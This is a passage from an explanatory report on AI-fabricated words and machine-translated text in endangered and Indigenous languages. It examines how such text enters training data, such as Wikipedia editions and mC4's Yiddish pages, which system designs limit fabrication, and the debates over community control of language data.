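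Fluent readers can still miss fabricated words. Castilho and colleagues warn that many respelled English words could pass for Irish in casual reading. ChatGPT's smaller model translated "bending moments" as *laigeas*, which looks and sounds Irish but contains no meaningful parts. A reader unsure of the engineering term might assume the translation was correct.

Speakers can also reject genuine words from other dialects. Lewis's failure to recognise *kostaw* is strong evidence of fabrication mainly because the book had so many other errors.

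A fluent speaker may not have the right to approve a text for everyone else. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, by the First Peoples' Cultural Council of British Columbia and the Endangered Languages Project, with Pine (2026), lists questions for communities to ask technology companies. One is how a company knows that the speakers it works with have the "mandate and authority" to verify information that belongs to their community. Without this check, a company could hire one willing speaker and describe the result as approved.

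### Why learners are the easiest to mislead

A fluent speaker can check a doubtful word against a lifetime of hearing the language. A learner who is using a book to build that knowledge cannot do this, because every verb it lists is equally unfamiliar, whether right or wrong.

A beginner who checks the book against the few words they know may even trust the rest of it more. Beginners learn common words such as *nâpêw* early, and models are more likely to get those words right. This is an inference, as nobody seems to have tested how learners judge such books.

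Learners can still look for clues outside the language by searching for the author and ISBN and reading the reviews. Becking also recommends looking for sudden changes of tone, missing sources and unfilled placeholders. Sometimes the English alone is enough, as when the book's example for "life" was translated as "Life is a journey, and if you embrace it", with the second half repeated twice more. But these clues only help with careless work, because a seller could fix the English and register an ISBN without correcting any of the Cree.

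An undetected error harms learners beyond the money they spent on the book. McLeod-Shabogesic worries that new learners will try out what they have learned, then be hurt and discouraged when it proves wrong. Many families lost their languages because Canada's residential and day schools punished children for speaking them, so being corrected can be more painful than in a French class. Teachers then have to help learners unlearn the false words before teaching them the correct ones.

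### What checking costs a community

Checking a text takes far more skilled time than producing it. In the invented example, a speaker who spent three minutes on each of the 140 flagged words would need seven hours, nearly five of them for valid words. Reading everything takes longer. If the Sanskrit volume has 1,000 entries, as its title suggests, checking it at two minutes per entry would take over 33 hours.

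Speakers of a large language can divide the work of detecting fabrications among many people, but a small language has few speakers to do it. NPR's *Meet the robots programmed by kids to speak their Indigenous languages* (2026) gives estimates of fewer than 10,000 speakers of Anishinaabemowin in the United States and around 25,000 in Canada. Some Native American languages have a few dozen fluent speakers, and others have none. Even the Anishinaabemowin totals can mislead, because few people may know a particular dialect. The grandmother of Danielle Boyer, the inventor in NPR's story, is one of the last fluent speakers of her dialect.

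Fluent speakers of endangered languages are often elderly, and teachers, families and researchers all want their time. Checking a fraudulent book takes time they could spend talking with learners or recording stories. Pine and the two organisations warn that false information can do disproportionate harm where few fluent speakers remain. If none remain, a community can check a word only against recordings and documents, which may not contain it.

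To limit the work, Arppe proposes that linguists analyse the books for a few languages and send a summary to Canada's Indigenous Languages Commissioner. Because the books share a format, evidence against a few might persuade Amazon to remove everything from the same source, so the other communities would not have to check their own. This would work only while the books stayed recognisable as a series, and someone would have to keep watching for new listings.

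## Do fabricated texts end up in training data?

Researchers have found machine-made text, some of it nonsense, in collections that developers use to train language models. They haven't shown that this text caused a particular model's errors, since a model can also invent words when it has seen too little of a language.

### How errors could feed themselves

The suspected loop starts when someone uses a translation tool or chatbot to make a web page in a small language. A data-collection program finds the page, labels it as that language and adds it to a training set. A model trained on the set learns the page's invented words along with the real ones. People then publish text the model wrote, and the next data-collection program finds that too. The suspect Cree and Ojibwe books on Amazon are probably examples of such publishing.

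Whether the loop makes an error more common depends on how many new copies each old one leads to. Suppose 100 collected pages contain an invented word, and a model trained on them produces text with the word that users publish on 150 new pages. If collectors gather 80 per cent of those, the next collection gains 120 pages with the word and the one after that gains 144. If they gather half, the gains shrink to 75 and then 56. Nobody seems to have measured the ratio of new copies to old ones for any language.

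Small languages are more exposed because they have less genuine text to dilute the errors. Five hundred false pages would make up a third of a collection with 1,000 genuine ones, but only a tiny fraction of the millions of pages in English.

### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Wikipedia is often one of the few public sources of text in a small language, and developers tend to assume that its quality is high. That assumption was wrong for the edition in Greenlandic, or Kalaallisut. Jacob Judah's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, September 2025) reports that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of it, and that Kenneth Wehr began by deleting almost everything when he took over the edition.

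Machine-made nonsense kept appearing on Greenlandic Wikipedia, first from experimental translation programs for Greenlandic and later from tools such as Google Translate. The only active administrator had to find and delete it, with no community to help. On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the edition. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces the committee's reasons. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. The committee also cited the risk of harm to the language. It asked that any remaining articles go to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions.

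Even a fairly secure language such as Greenlandic may therefore have too few volunteers to keep fabricated text out of an encyclopedia. Closing the edition prevents new pages, but it can't remove copies developers have already downloaded. The decision doesn't show which models, if any, were trained on those pages.

### Estimates for other editions

Judah's report also gives estimates for other languages. MIT Technology Review examined the Inuktitut edition and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. Volunteers working on four African editions estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. These are informed guesses by people who know the editions, and another reader might disagree about which text counts as corrected.

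Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, studied articles on 150 concepts, such as democracy, pilgrimage and DNA, in 20 Wikipedia editions. As a side check, Chen applied a repeatable rule that flagged an article if its author had used Wikipedia's own translation tool or had a username ending in "bot", or if more than half of its recent editors had such usernames. The rule flagged 44 of the 106 Swahili articles (41.5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent for Hindi, 13 per cent for Vietnamese and at most 7 per cent for most European editions.

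A flagged page isn't necessarily wrong, because a fluent speaker may have used the translation tool for a first draft and then corrected every sentence. The rule also misses text that someone translated elsewhere and pasted in.

The 106 articles on well-known concepts also don't represent the whole Swahili edition. Such a sample can differ widely from the full edition, as it does in Vietnamese. In *Machines in the Margins*, a review of automated writing for Wikipedia, Reeves and Simperl (2025) report that programs generated more than half of all Vietnamese articles, about four times the share that Chen flagged. Much of the difference is probably because programs write more often about towns and species than about concepts like democracy.

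### Repetitive pages and false ones

Machine-made text is not always fabricated. A simple program can fill a correct sentence with names and numbers from a table, and the result may be true. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) found 48 articles with identical text on different municipalities in the Wikipedia edition for Dagbani, a language of Ghana. If that text is good Dagbani, a model can learn from it, but it learns nothing new from the other 47 copies.

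They ran three filters over every edition except English. One removed characters from scripts the language doesn't use, another removed exact duplicates, and the last removed near-duplicates. Together the filters removed 29 per cent of the articles but only 12 per cent of the characters, because repetitive articles tend to be short. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60 per cent of its 33,819 articles to the exact-duplicate filter alone. Many of these contained only the word *Ìtokasí* ("reference").

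The script filter revealed a different problem in Cherokee, which has its own writing system. One article about birds that eat carrion was largely in English, with Cherokee words inserted into the sentences. Training on this article would expose a model to real Cherokee words in English word order.

By these tests, 113 editions in the least-resourced languages fell into the best of four quality groups, which Tatariya and colleagues take as a sign of dedicated moderators. That may be right for some editions, but the filters can't distinguish machine translation from human writing. An unintelligible Greenlandic article would have passed all three filters if it was unique and used the Latin alphabet. A place in the best group is therefore not evidence that speakers would understand the text.

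Text also moves between Wikipedia editions. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) warns that translating an AI-generated article into other languages spreads its errors and makes their origin harder to trace. In the Italian edition, one detector flagged 57 articles that a single contributor had translated from French as AI-generated, but another detector did not. An estimate based on only one detector might therefore count a translation as AI-generated or miss it.

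### Translated pages on the web

Web pages supply far more training text than Wikipedia. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) grouped 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages with their translations. On average, a translated sentence in the ten languages with the most text existed in four languages, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least.

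They take many versions of a sentence as a sign of machine translation, because few publishers would pay people to translate an ordinary web page into many languages. The subjects fit this explanation. Most of the 100 short sentences they traced, all of which existed in eight or more languages, came from low-quality English articles on topics such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. The likely purpose was advertising revenue.

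An automatic quality score was also 6.2 points lower for sentences that appeared in eight or more languages than for sentences that appeared in only two. The study measured this only for translations between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. Translations into small languages are probably worse, but the study did not score them. It also had no totals for the amount of text in the 36 smallest languages, so it could only infer that machine translation makes up much of the web in those languages.

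The pages date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT. Thompson and colleagues do not expect the pattern in languages that translation tools don't support, which at the time included most endangered languages. A language loses that protection once a translation tool supports it, as happened with Greenlandic. Chatbots may already have weakened the protection, since they will try to write in a language such as Koryak even if they weren't designed to.

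### The Yiddish pages of mC4

The clearest audit of a training set covers the Yiddish part of mC4, a public collection of web text in 101 languages that Google assembled to train its mT5 model. About 144,000 of its pages are labeled as Yiddish. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *MAMELOSHNLM*, looked for web addresses showing that a page was one of many automatic versions of the same site. They also ran a second program to identify the language and checked hundreds of sites and sample pages by hand.

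| What the page contains | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yiddish from known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
| Machine-translated text | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Hebrew labelled as Yiddish | 31,485 | 21.9% |
| Fragments, mixed pages and small unlisted sources | 8,871 | 6.2% |

The figure for machine translation is a minimum, because a page with an ordinary address could also be machine-translated. Without the Hebrew pages and the last group, at least 41 per cent of the pages are machine-translated. A filter that removed only pages in the wrong language would therefore raise the share of machine translation.

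Yiddish has roughly a million speakers and a large printed literature. A language with neither might have far fewer genuine pages, but it might also have far fewer translated ones if no translation tool supports it. The audit counts pages and doesn't record how many invented words the translations contain.

### How bad text gets the right label

Hebrew and Yiddish share an alphabet, which helps explain why a program confused them. Nonsense in a small language creates a less obvious problem. Collectors sort web pages with a language identifier, a program that learns to recognize each language from labelled samples. Many identifiers learn from Wikipedia, including the one behind CCNet, a system for dividing web crawls by language. If the samples for a language are mostly bad machine translations, the identifier may become more likely to select similar pages.

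Tatariya and colleagues could not use a standard language identifier to check Wikipedia's languages, because most identifiers that cover them all were trained on Wikipedia. They checked scripts instead, but this can't detect English in an edition that uses the Latin alphabet.

Benchmarks that use Wikipedia as their reference have a related weakness, since a false page can make a model's false answer look correct.

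### Scots and Inari Saami

People, as well as machines, can produce fabricated text in a small language. In August 2020, Scots speakers learned that an American teenager who did not know Scots had written about 23,000 articles in the Scots Wikipedia. Nicolás Rivero of the news site Quartz described the articles' language as English with a put-on Scottish accent. Editors deleted most of the articles, and the edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021. A model trained on a copy from before the deletions may have learned the teenager's spellings as Scots.

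The case predates ChatGPT, so a false page in a training set is not necessarily evidence of the loop. It also shows how a single contributor can outweigh everyone else who writes in a small language. Deleting the pages took a public scandal and a review by people who knew Scots, and such a review would be hard to arrange for many endangered languages.

The Inari Saami edition has avoided this, although the language, spoken in northern Finland, has only a few hundred speakers, far fewer than Greenlandic or Scots. According to Judah, fluent speakers copy-edit its articles, and the editors care more about quality than about the number of pages. A small edition can therefore be a sound source of text if enough speakers choose to work on it, but this one example doesn't show how many other editions could do the same.

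### Training models on translated text

To test whether translated text harms a model, Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small models, with 125 million parameters, only on text that another model had translated into English from 24 languages. Kunz trained other models on the same amount of text that people had written in English, a language for which good tests exist.

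One test measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Another test measured how often a model scored a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one. The table gives perplexity on English web text and results on the grammar test for models trained on 100 megabytes or one gigabyte of data.

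| Training text | Perplexity, 100 MB | Perplexity, 1 GB | Grammar, 100 MB | Grammar, 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in English | 29.1 | 15.3 | 67.1% | 75.4% |
| Translated from Swedish | 38.2 | 21.0 | 67.7% | 74.4% |
| Translated from Tamil | 46.8 | 25.2 | 67.5% | 73.5% |
| Translated from Arabic | 46.5 | 23.5 | 65.1% | 70.9% |

The model trained on original English predicted real English better than any model trained on translations. The web text in this test favoured that model, because its training text came from the same collection, but the model also did better on news, textbooks and travel guides. The grammar results were closer. With 100 megabytes of training text, the models trained on translations from Swedish and Tamil scored slightly higher than the original-English model and fell behind only with more data.

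Translation harmed vocabulary more clearly than grammar. The original English contained about 836,000 distinct word forms, while the translations contained between 351,000 and 611,000. A model trained on translations can't learn words the translator never uses, so in an endangered language it might learn the common words and have to guess more of the rest. However, the experiment did not count invented words.

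Translating into English is also easier than translating from it, because models are best at English. Kunz therefore regards the results as an upper limit on how well models trained on translations can do. Text translated into Greenlandic or Inuktitut would probably be much worse.

Translated text can still be useful in training. Kunz cites experiments by Doshi and colleagues in which adding text translated from English improved models for Indian languages. Replacing original text with translations makes a model worse, but adding translations to a small amount of original text may help if the translations are good enough. Most endangered languages lack the fairly good translation tools that Indian languages have.

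### What filtering and cleaner text have shown

Removing bad text from a real collection comes closer to testing the loop. Tatariya and colleagues trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of Wikipedia editions. The models trained on filtered text mostly did as well or better, with the largest gains in the lowest-quality editions. They had less text to learn from, so the discarded text must have been of little use. But it was mainly repeated pages and text in the wrong script, so the result is only weak evidence about the effects of machine translation or invented words.

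Katz and colleagues avoided mC4 and built their own Yiddish collection of 915 million words, about four-fifths of it from digitised books. They used it to continue training Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting model outperformed open models of similar size on a range of Yiddish tasks, and its Yiddish sounded less German and less like a translation.

That is good evidence for the new collection, but it doesn't show how much harm the old one did. Their model was trained on far more Yiddish than mC4 contains, and the Yiddish was also better. Either difference could explain the gain. Separating them would require training another copy of Llama on the same amount of Yiddish from mC4.

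### Tracing an error to its source

If the same false word appears in a training set and in a model's output, the model may have learned it from that set. For example, a chatbot that repeatedly writes an invented Greenlandic word may have learned it from several deleted Wikipedia pages that contain it, if those pages are older than its training data. But two models can also invent the same word independently. Any model that adds Irish endings to English verbs might produce *tendeann*. An odd misspelling that no rule predicts would be better evidence that a model learned the word from its training data.

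Outsiders can rarely make even this check for a commercial chatbot, because its developer usually keeps the training text secret. They can make it for models trained on public collections such as mC4.

A controlled experiment would avoid the problem, and most of what it requires already exists for Yiddish. Researchers could train three copies of the same model. The first would learn from the 60,587 genuine pages in mC4, the second from those pages and the 42,765 machine-translated ones, and the third from the genuine pages and an equal number of words from the new collection. All three would use the same tokeniser and training settings, and the researchers would repeat each run several times to allow for chance.

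Yiddish speakers would then mark invented words and false meanings in the three models' writing without knowing which model produced which text. If the model trained with translations invented more words than the model trained on genuine pages alone, the translations would have done harm. If it invented fewer, but still more than the model trained with extra genuine text, the translations would have helped, but less than the extra genuine text.

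The experiment could also test whether models pick up particular words. Researchers could plant 50 made-up words in the translated pages, all irregular enough that a model would be unlikely to invent them. If only the model trained on those pages used the words, it would clearly have learned them there. Varying the number of copies would show how often a false word has to appear before a model uses it.

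The reading would be manageable in Yiddish. If one model invented 5 words per 1,000 and another 8, samples of 20,000 words from each would contain about 100 and 160 inventions. If the inventions were independent, that difference would be nearly four times what chance would typically produce. But models repeat their inventions, so a real test would need longer samples. At 2,000 words an hour, one speaker could read 20,000 words from each of the three models in 30 hours.

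If a language has only a few elderly speakers, 30 hours of reading is a lot to ask of them, and there may be too little genuine text to train even one of the models. Researchers could instead repeat the Yiddish experiment with a tenth or a hundredth of the genuine pages, to see whether the same amount of translated text does more harm when there is less genuine text.

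## What reduces fabrication, and who should control the data?

The surest way to stop a program from inventing words is to limit what it can output. A robot that only plays recordings of speakers can't invent a word, but it also can't say anything new. Programs that generate new text can do much more, and better data makes them more accurate, but nothing in their design prevents them from inventing words. People who care about endangered languages disagree about whether technology companies should have that data.

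The table compares five designs. Its entries follow from how each design works, not from tests.

| Design | What it can output | Can it invent a word? | What users give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | Recordings of speakers | No | Everything nobody has recorded |
| Rule-based sentence builder | Sentences made from listed words and endings | Only if the list or the rules are wrong | Most vocabulary and all complex sentences |
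| Lookup in a vetted dictionary or archive | Existing entries | No, unless a model rewrites the entry | New sentences and explanations |
| Grammar book in the prompt | Any text | Yes | Little |
| Model trained on the language | Any text | Yes, but probably less often | Little |

### Recordings and lookups

Danielle Boyer's SkoBots are toy robots that sit on a child's shoulder and teach Anishinaabemowin. When a child asks for the word for "bear", the robot recognises the question and plays a recording of *makwa*. It uses no synthetic speech or generative AI, so NPR concludes that it will never make things up. It could mistake "bear" for another word and play the wrong recording, but the child would at least hear a real word. Nobody seems to have published how often the robot makes this mistake.

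The robots' range of responses is very small. Holden Hoy, a 12-year-old whom Boyer mentors, programmed his robot to answer three questions for a school fair. Boyer accepts this limit because she wants children to learn from people. Smithsonian magazine's *Can A.I. Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?* reports that the robots accompany youth language classes and that her team gently turns down individuals who ask to buy one.

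A lookup system has broader coverage. *Safe Mode* (Russell, 2026), an article in the northern Canadian magazine Up Here, gives an example from Michael Sherbert, a researcher at Queen's University and a member of the Algonquins of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation. If a user asked for the Algonquin word for "beaver", the system would return *amik* from its database, but it couldn't use the word in a sentence or explain anything about it. If the word were missing, the system could report that it had no entry, much like the database that Kalai and colleagues describe as never hallucinating.

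A lookup system still repeats any mistake in its entries, and a learner may get a word from the wrong dialect. It also protects less against fabrication if developers add a language model to turn entries into conversation, because the model can put invented words around the real one.

The same approach can prevent fabricated stories. Masheli, a chatbot by the computer scientist Jacqueline Brixey, converses in Choctaw and English and draws on a collection of animal stories. If it reproduces them unchanged, it can't fabricate a Choctaw story. Brixey told Smithsonian magazine that ChatGPT makes up stories and presents them as tribal.

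### Sentences built by rule

Owens Valley Paiute, an Indigenous language of California, is critically endangered and has almost no publicly available text. *LLM-Assisted Rule Based Machine Translation for Low/No-Resource Languages* (Coleman, Krishnamachari and colleagues, 2024) describes a translator built so that the language model never handles the Paiute words.

The user works from menus to choose a subject, a verb and, if the verb allows one, an object. The program offers only endings that fit the choices so far. A noun subject, for example, takes *-ii* if it is near the speaker and *-uu* if it is distant. The program then describes the finished sentence in English terms, such as "subject: dog, near; verb: see; tense: future", and GPT-3.5 turns this description into an English sentence.

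Coleman and colleagues generated 100 random sentences this way and judged 98 of the English translations accurate. Many sentences were absurd, such as "That house sneezed", but that doesn't matter in a test of grammar. The marking looks slightly inconsistent, because "These are running" counted as wrong while "I am laughing", from a verb with the same ending, counted as right. With only 100 sentences, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 93 to nearly 100 per cent.

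The 98 per cent figure measures the English alone. The Paiute sentences are correct only if the menus and rules are correct, and writing those took expert knowledge of the language. The translations also lose information. "The jackrabbit is eating the worm" is accurate, but the Paiute endings show that the worm is present and the jackrabbit is not.

Translating from English is harder because users can type anything. The language model first breaks the input into simple sentences and drops adjectives, adverbs and most other detail. The program then builds those sentences in Paiute. If it doesn't have a Paiute word, it leaves the English word in brackets. "My brother and I went hiking" became the Paiute for "[brother] went" and "I went". The translation lost the detail about hiking, but the program didn't invent a word for "brother". A learner can see that the word is missing and ask a speaker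 for it.

Coleman and colleagues scored these translations without having a speaker judge them. They measured how close in meaning the original was to three English versions: the simplified sentences, the same sentences with any missing vocabulary blanked out, and the Paiute translated back into English. Averaged over all three, scores ranged from 0.83 for complex sentences to 0.94 for the simplest. A score of 1 means identical, and unrelated sentences averaged 0.57. Translating the Paiute back into English raises the score when words were left in English. "Birds will migrate and return" scored 0.94 after being translated back, although the program had no Paiute for either verb. This method can also lower the score of a correct translation. "She is cooking" came back as "He is cooking" and scored 0.84, because Paiute pronouns don't mark gender.

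The translator's whole vocabulary fits on one page, so its main weakness is that it can translate only a limited range of sentences. Coleman told Smithsonian magazine that the approach guarantees grammatical output, which holds as long as the rules assemble the sentence. But Smithsonian and WHYY's *How some endangered language speakers get creative with AI for preservation efforts* both describe Coleman teaching the rules and vocabulary to the language model itself. If a model wrote the Paiute, it could misapply a rule or invent a word.

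### A grammar book in the prompt

Over half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar. A developer could put these books into a model's prompt and ask it to translate, without training it further. Tanzer and colleagues reported in 2024 that this worked for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that the models had not seen. Their result suggested that a model could learn a language from a linguist's description of it.

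Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book had helped in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. They separated the book's translated examples from its grammatical explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below are chrF++ scores, which range from 0 to 100 and measure how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

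| What Gemini received | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more translated sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the book but accounted for most of the gain. The explanations did not improve translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but this lead shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues labeled the parts of each word in the examples. Scores also rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. The explanations therefore seem to have helped mainly by mentioning more Kalamang words.

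Tanzer and colleagues were still right that one book can help a great deal, since it tripled the score for translation into Kalamang. The dispute matters most to people deciding how to use a few speakers' time. For translation, Aycock and colleagues recommend collecting translated sentences instead of writing more description. Grammar did help with other tasks. Gemini labelled the parts of Kalamang words best when given the examples and a long, standardised list of the language's grammatical features. Explanations also help human learners, whom the experiment did not test.

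These results fit the idea that models invent words when they lack the real ones, but the experiment didn't count invented words. An invented word can also raise the chrF++ score if it shares letters with the right one. Aycock and colleagues could not find proficient Kalamang speakers to judge the output, and the test had only 100 sentences. A newer model might also make better use of the explanations.

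### Models trained on the language

Further training can greatly improve a model if there is enough text. *Konkani LLM* (2026) reports that training on Konkani, an Indian language with about two million speakers, raised the chrF++ score of Qwen2.5-14B from 25.8 to 69.0. The trained model scored higher than the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 (63.1), but lower than GPT-5.2 (74.0) and the leading Gemini model (92.1). These scores can't be compared with those for Kalamang, which come from a different test. They also don't show how often the models still invented Konkani words.

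The best-known case of a community training its own system is a speech recogniser, which transcribes speech rather than composing text. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, had about 30 years of recordings in te reo, the Māori language. It began work on the recogniser in 2016 and taught its own people to label the recordings, including their cultural context. WHYY reports 92 per cent accuracy, which means about one word in 12 is wrong if the figure is a share of words. Users can check a doubtful word against the recording, but they have no recording to check when a chatbot invents a word.

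Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, argues that Māori should set the standard for translation quality. He once typed a Māori sentence meaning "Men and women hold on to the land" into a popular translation tool, which returned "white man, white woman, keep the land".

### Who checks the words

Four Māori and northern Canadian projects use speakers as checkers, but at different stages. Te Hiku's speakers labelled the recordings before training. At Heritage Lab, a non-profit working on the Inuktitut of Nunavik in northern Quebec, a language committee verifies every word before it enters the system. The First Nation of Na-Cho Nyäk Dun in Yukon plans to have Elders vet AI-suggested words before anyone uses them. The government of Nunavut hired Inuktitut speakers to check the output of Microsoft's translator after the company had trained it on public documents.

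The amount of checking needed depends heavily on the stage at which it happens. A committee can check every entry in a 5,000-entry dictionary once. A machine translator can produce endless new sentences, so speakers can check only a sample, and a fault may appear in a sentence that nobody has read.

Heritage Lab began in 2024, partly in response to AI-generated books on Amazon that purported to teach Inuktitut. LEARN Quebec (2025) reports that teachers and students in Nunavik had also been getting inaccurate answers from AI systems about Inuit culture. Heritage Lab now offers an online dictionary with recordings of real people, a document scanner and a character that answers questions about Nunavik artists. The system runs on a computer the size of a toaster and has no steady long-term funding.

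Na-Cho Nyäk Dun faces a harder problem, because its dialect of Northern Tutchone has only six fluent speakers. Most of its project, Kwän Dék'án' Do ("to keep the fire burning"), relies on recordings of Elders, who appear as holograms telling stories and teaching words. The AI will propose Northern Tutchone words for things that have no name in the language. These words are deliberate inventions, so the Elders have to decide whether each one makes sense, not whether anyone already says it. Because the words are proposed openly, any that the Elders accept are coinages rather than fabrications.

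Russell does not report how many words the Elders, committee members or hired speakers rejected. These counts would be among the best available measures of fabrication, because they would come from people who know the language.

### The case for giving general models more text

In September 2026, 60 organisations set a five-year goal of making AI tools usable for 3.4 billion people whose languages current models handle badly. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists the signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. The signatories plan to share data under open licences and use tests to track progress.

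The strongest argument for this plan is that people will use general models anyway, and the models will write in small languages whether or not they have learned them. Errors can be dangerous. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her water has broken, which a model could translate as her having "thrown away water". There is also evidence that more text helps. Languages with larger Wikipedias scored higher in the tests by Lucas and colleagues, and a few hundred extra sentences improved translation even in Kalamang.

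Communities also cannot count on companies to do this unprompted. At IGF's *Open Forum #73 Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age* (2025), Ole-Henrik Bjørkmo Lifjell of the Sámi Parliament's governing council warned that large technology companies may not see Indigenous languages as profitable markets.

One reply is that the goal is measured in people rather than languages. Supporting a language with 34 million speakers brings the coalition one per cent closer to its target, while supporting Na-Cho Nyäk Dun's dialect, which has six speakers, makes almost no difference. The coalition could reach its target without improving AI support for any endangered language. Many endangered languages also lack enough text for training. Coleman told WHYY that translation systems train on millions of sentences and that "we just don't have that many".

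Communities can also benefit from better data without giving it to a general model. Aycock and colleagues trained a translation model with only 1.3 billion parameters on the Kalamang book's examples. Training took an hour on a single graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, and 38.7 with 400 more sentences. It did worse into English, scoring 28.6 with the book's examples alone. A community could run a model of that size on its own computer. But a small translator can't answer a health question in Kalamang, which a general model may one day be able to do.

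### Fears of losing control

Opponents of open release point out that sharing data is hard to undo. Smithsonian magazine reports that Boyer and Brixey let participants withdraw their recordings at any time. They can keep this promise while they hold the only copies. Once data is public under an open licence, others may copy it and train models on it, and nobody can recall all of those copies and models.

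Pine and the two language organisations report that Meta built synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages of Canada from recordings it had taken from a religious audio site, apparently against the site's terms. It then released the models without the knowledge of the people recorded. The recordings improved the models' coverage of the languages, but the speakers had no say in their use. The organisations want communities to own both the data and the models, and advise them to consider restricting public access to some or all of their language data. AIPP (2026), a network of Indigenous organisations in Asia, likewise demands that companies obtain collective consent before using Indigenous languages or knowledge.

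This objection would apply even to an accurate model. In Coleman's tribe, people are supposed to tell certain stories only in winter, and a model that had learned them correctly could still tell them in summer. Boyer told NPR that putting accurate information into the models means "giving away sacred information" to companies that don't have Indigenous people's interests at heart.

Withholding data also has drawbacks. It doesn't stop a chatbot from attempting the language or a seller from publishing the result, and it may leave machine translations as the main text available to developers. Muhammad Abdul-Mageed, a language technology researcher at the University of British Columbia, worries in RCI's *Inuit innovators turn to AI to revitalize Inuktitut* that some communities will miss out on benefits in education and health. But he adds that others should respect a community's decision to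 reject the technology.

A community need not make the same choice for all its data. Speakers could publish a dictionary and everyday prose, as the editors of the Inari Saami Wikipedia do, and keep ceremonies and genealogies private. The published text would help models with ordinary vocabulary, but not with questions about ancestors.

Control over Inuktitut language data differs between projects. The government of Nunavut supplied documents to Microsoft, and Russell reports that Northerners working in AI saw this as handing data to big technology companies. AingA.I., an Inuit-led company in Iqaluit, has collected thousands of hours of speech for its own translation app. Its founder, Kirt Ejesiak, wants AI in Inuktut (the Inuit language in all its dialects) to be made by Inuit and for their benefit. Canada's National Research Council works with Indigenous organisations, which keep the copyright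 to the data and the systems. No one seems to have compared how often the resulting tools invent words, so it isn't known whether Indigenous control makes them more or less accurate.

### Doubts that models revitalise languages

Some activists object even to accurate models. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) reports that Marco Martínez, an Ayuujk activist from Mexico, considers it a mistake to believe that a language revives once an AI system has learned it. In his view, planning and parents passing the language on to their children sustain it. A perfect chatbot could exist for a language that no child speaks. Pine and colleagues add that exaggerated promises about AI draw money and attention away from community work that keeps languages in use.

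Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, an Ayuujk linguist, criticises governments for encouraging storytelling apps in Indigenous languages but not systems for hospitals, courts or public offices, where people could use the languages every day. Her criticism partly supports the coalition, which wants AI to work in health and public services. Aguilar Gil has also written that nobody would dispute including Indigenous languages in AI if digital technologies were collective goods with fair access. She therefore objects largely to who owns the technology and who profits from it.

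Defenders of the tools can point to learners who use them. Evan Laye, who is Red River Métis and advises the National Research Council, told RCI that language-learning technology has helped him and his relatives use more Michif in daily life. This is one family's experience, and it concerns learning tools in general, not chatbots. Michael Running Wolf, whose team in Quebec develops speech recognition for Indigenous languages, says its only goal is "more speakers". That is a good measure of success, but neither he nor the other developers in these reports give a count of new speakers.

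In May 2026, fifteen activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal or Ch'ol met in Chiapas, Mexico, to discuss whether they wanted to use AI at all. According to CODI's *Celebrating Indigenous Voices, Languages and Rights in the Digital Age*, participants saw possible benefits for preserving language and culture, but felt pressure to develop the technology and wanted to decide at their own pace. CODI itself signed the coalition's statement. Delaying recording is risky for a language with six elderly speakers, but a community can record its Elders now and decide about models later.

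### Shared governance

Data commons are meant to offer an option between open release and a locked archive. The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* describes them as frameworks in which a community collectively decides who may use its data and how the benefits return to it. A community could, for example, let a university use its dictionary for a spellchecker, charge a company for the same data and refuse both access to data about its ceremonies. It could also require speakers to approve a model before release, which would give them a chance to catch fabricated words.

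UNESCO, Microsoft and the governance research centre The GovLab held a meeting about data commons in New York on 22 September 2026. The conclusions, which UNESCO published in October and AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) summarises, call for Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of a system's design, instead of merely being included. In *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Verhulst, Harris and colleagues describe data commons as a "middle path" for communities that face both exclusion from AI and extraction of their knowledge.

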